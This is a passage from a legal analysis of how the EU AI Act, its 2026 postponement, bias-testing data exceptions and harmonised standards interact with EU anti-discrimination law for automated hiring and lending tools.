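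Claimants may gain more from the Act's documentation rules. A provider's technical documentation must include the metrics it used to measure potentially discriminatory impacts. Under the revised Article 77, national bodies that enforce non-discrimination law can obtain this documentation through the market surveillance authority, the regulator that supervises the Act. The authority must request documents from the provider or deployer where necessary. An applicant in Galina Meister's position has no such right, but an equality body could use this route to learn which disparities a vendor had measured before selling the tool.

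### The delay to December 2027

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. For AI in products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028.

If a system was on the market before the new date, the duties apply only once its provider significantly changes the design. The date of the first sale counts, so a vendor that sells a screening tool to one customer in November 2027 could go on selling the same tool to others for years without examining its data under Article 10. It is unclear whether retraining the model on new data would count as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

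The delay does not affect the equality directives. A rejected applicant can claim indirect discrimination over a tool that the AI Act does not yet cover, but she is less likely to find helpful documentation until the Act's duties apply.

### Using sensitive data to detect bias

The GDPR in principle prohibits companies from processing the data on ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation that they would need to compare selection rates on those grounds. The prohibition does not cover sex or age, so companies can more easily compare selection rates between men and women or between age groups.

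Regulation 2026/1744 moved the AI Act's exception for detecting bias into a new Article 4a and widened it. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, a provider of a high-risk system may process sensitive data if this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias and if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. The provider must restrict access to the sensitive data, prevent their reuse, keep them from other parties and record its reasons for processing them. It must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

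The exception previously covered only providers of high-risk systems. It now also covers deployers of those systems, and providers and deployers of other AI systems, where a bias is likely to cause prohibited discrimination or similar harm. An employer can therefore use it to test how a purchased tool treats applicants of different ethnic origins. But the extension "does not create any obligation" to run such a test.

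The conditions could also make later proof harder. An outside auditor could not receive individual records under this exception, and a company that deleted them could not repeat the calculation for a court. A careful company would keep the selection rates and group sizes, which do not identify anyone.

Before this change, he and colleagues designed an alternative with the job platform InfoJobs. After applicants learn the result, an independent third party asks them to volunteer sensitive information. The third party and the hiring company then jointly calculate fairness metrics on encrypted data, so the company never sees any applicant's answers. The timing matters because consent given to a prospective employer is unlikely to be free.

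InfoJobs expected that low trust would lead to few and unrepresentative answers. If 5,000 people apply, 10% answer and 5% of those belong to a minority, the comparison includes only 25 people from that minority. Selecting one more of them would raise the group's selection rate by four percentage points.

### European standards on bias

The AI Act leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards. CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, draft them at the Commission's request, and the experts on their committees come largely from companies, national standards bodies and research institutes. Once the Commission has published a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, the authorities presume that a system meeting the standard satisfies the requirements of the Act that the standard covers (the "presumption of conformity").

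A joint committee of the two organisations has been working on a draft standard for managing bias, prEN 18283. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council gave the "delayed availability of standards" as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. A draft has no legal effect under the Act, so a provider could not rely on any metric or limit in it. The international technical report ISO/IEC TR 24027 (2021) describes demographic parity, equalised odds and other metrics but sets no limit for any of them.

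If the standards come too late or do too little to protect fundamental rights, the Commission can instead adopt "common specifications", which create the same presumption. The Commission could therefore set a number itself.

### Whether technical committees should choose the limit

Industry has practical reasons to want a threshold. He et al. report that InfoJobs, whose platform has over 10 million candidates, wanted recommended thresholds for triggering an alert and advice on how many candidates a comparison needs. Without these, a recruiter who sees a figure of 0.85 on a dashboard cannot tell whether to act on it. A European standard would give the same advice in all 27 member states, and committees can revise a standard more easily than legislators can amend a directive.

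Committees also have expertise that judges and legislators lack. Suppose a lender refuses 20 of every 100 men and 20 of every 100 women, but charges a higher rate to 20 of every 100 men and 40 of every 100 women, and offers everyone else the standard rate. An auditor who compared only approvals and refusals would find no disparity. Grazioso and colleagues warn that forcing decisions with several outcomes into two categories can hide such disparities, and propose metrics that cover all the outcomes. A standard could require a lender to report every outcome.

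The argument against letting standards bodies set a limit on disparity is that the limit is a choice about values. Grazioso and colleagues describe choosing a fairness criterion as an unavoidable normative choice, because the main criteria generally conflict. An engineer can calculate how many more men than women a model rejects in error, but technical training does not help to decide how many such errors society should accept. Defenders of contextual equality would add that the answer depends on the group and the harm, while a standard for all high-risk systems would have to cover both exam scoring and border control.

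Committee membership is also a problem, because large companies can pay employees to attend years of meetings and a Roma rights group or a small trade union usually cannot. A company with a seat may favour the limit that its own products already meet. People outside the committee have also found it hard to read the resulting standards, because standards bodies sell them. In 2024, in a case brought by Public.Resource.Org, the Court of Justice held that there was an overriding public interest in access to the harmonised standards at issue, because they form part of EU law.

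These arguments support dividing the work between standards committees and legislators. Committees are well placed to define how to calculate a selection rate, which outcomes to report, how to express uncertainty and how small a group can be before its ratio means little. Legislators should decide how large a disparity requires an explanation, because voters can remove them. A standard without a limit would still settle most of what opposing parties now dispute about the figures. But it would give developers less certainty than they want, and the committee would probably remain under pressure to set a limit.

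### When a system meets the standard and still disadvantages a group

If a future standard set a minimum ratio of 0.80, a company's screening tool that selected women at 0.85 of the men's rate for five years would meet that part of the standard. The authorities would presume that the tool complied with the matching requirement of the AI Act. A rejected woman could still sue under Directive 2006/54. In *Seymour-Smith*, the House of Lords accepted a persistent ratio of about 0.89 as enough, so a national court could reasonably find a particular disadvantage at 0.85. The company would then have to prove objective justification.

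The presumption of conformity would not protect a company against a discrimination claim, because it concerns the AI Act. The equality directives contain no similar rule. Regulation 2026/1744 requires the Commission to request standards that help companies comply with the AI Act and certain product laws at the same time, but the equality directives are not among those laws.

The Court of Justice took a similar approach to building materials in *James Elliott* (2016). An Irish builder blamed cracks in a building on the stone it had bought, and sued the supplier. EU law presumed that products meeting a harmonised standard were fit for use, but the Court held that this presumption did not bind an Irish court deciding whether goods were fit for purpose under the law of sale. Discrimination law is at least as separate from the AI Act as the law of sale was from the EU rules on building products,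 and it protects a fundamental right.

Compliance could still help the company as evidence. Its test records might show that it compared several models and chose the one with the smallest gap at similar accuracy, which is relevant to whether the tool was necessary. Meeting the limit would prove much less, since a tool can meet a limit of 0.80 when an equally accurate alternative achieves 0.95.

If the tool failed the standard, the claimant could offer that as a fact suggesting discrimination, but the AI Act would not require the court to accept it. A breach of the pay transparency rules shifts the burden of proof, but the legislators did not give a breach of Article 10 of the Act the same effect. A provider may also comply with the Act without following the standard, so a failure might show only that it had chosen a different method.

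Under Article 82 of the AI Act, if a market surveillance authority finds that a high-risk system complies with the Act but still endangers fundamental rights, it must require the company to remove the risk. If a member state or the European Parliament thought the limit in a harmonised standard was too lenient, it could formally object. The Commission could then withdraw the standard's reference from the Official Journal, and later systems that met the standard would no longer be presumed to comply with the requirements it covers.
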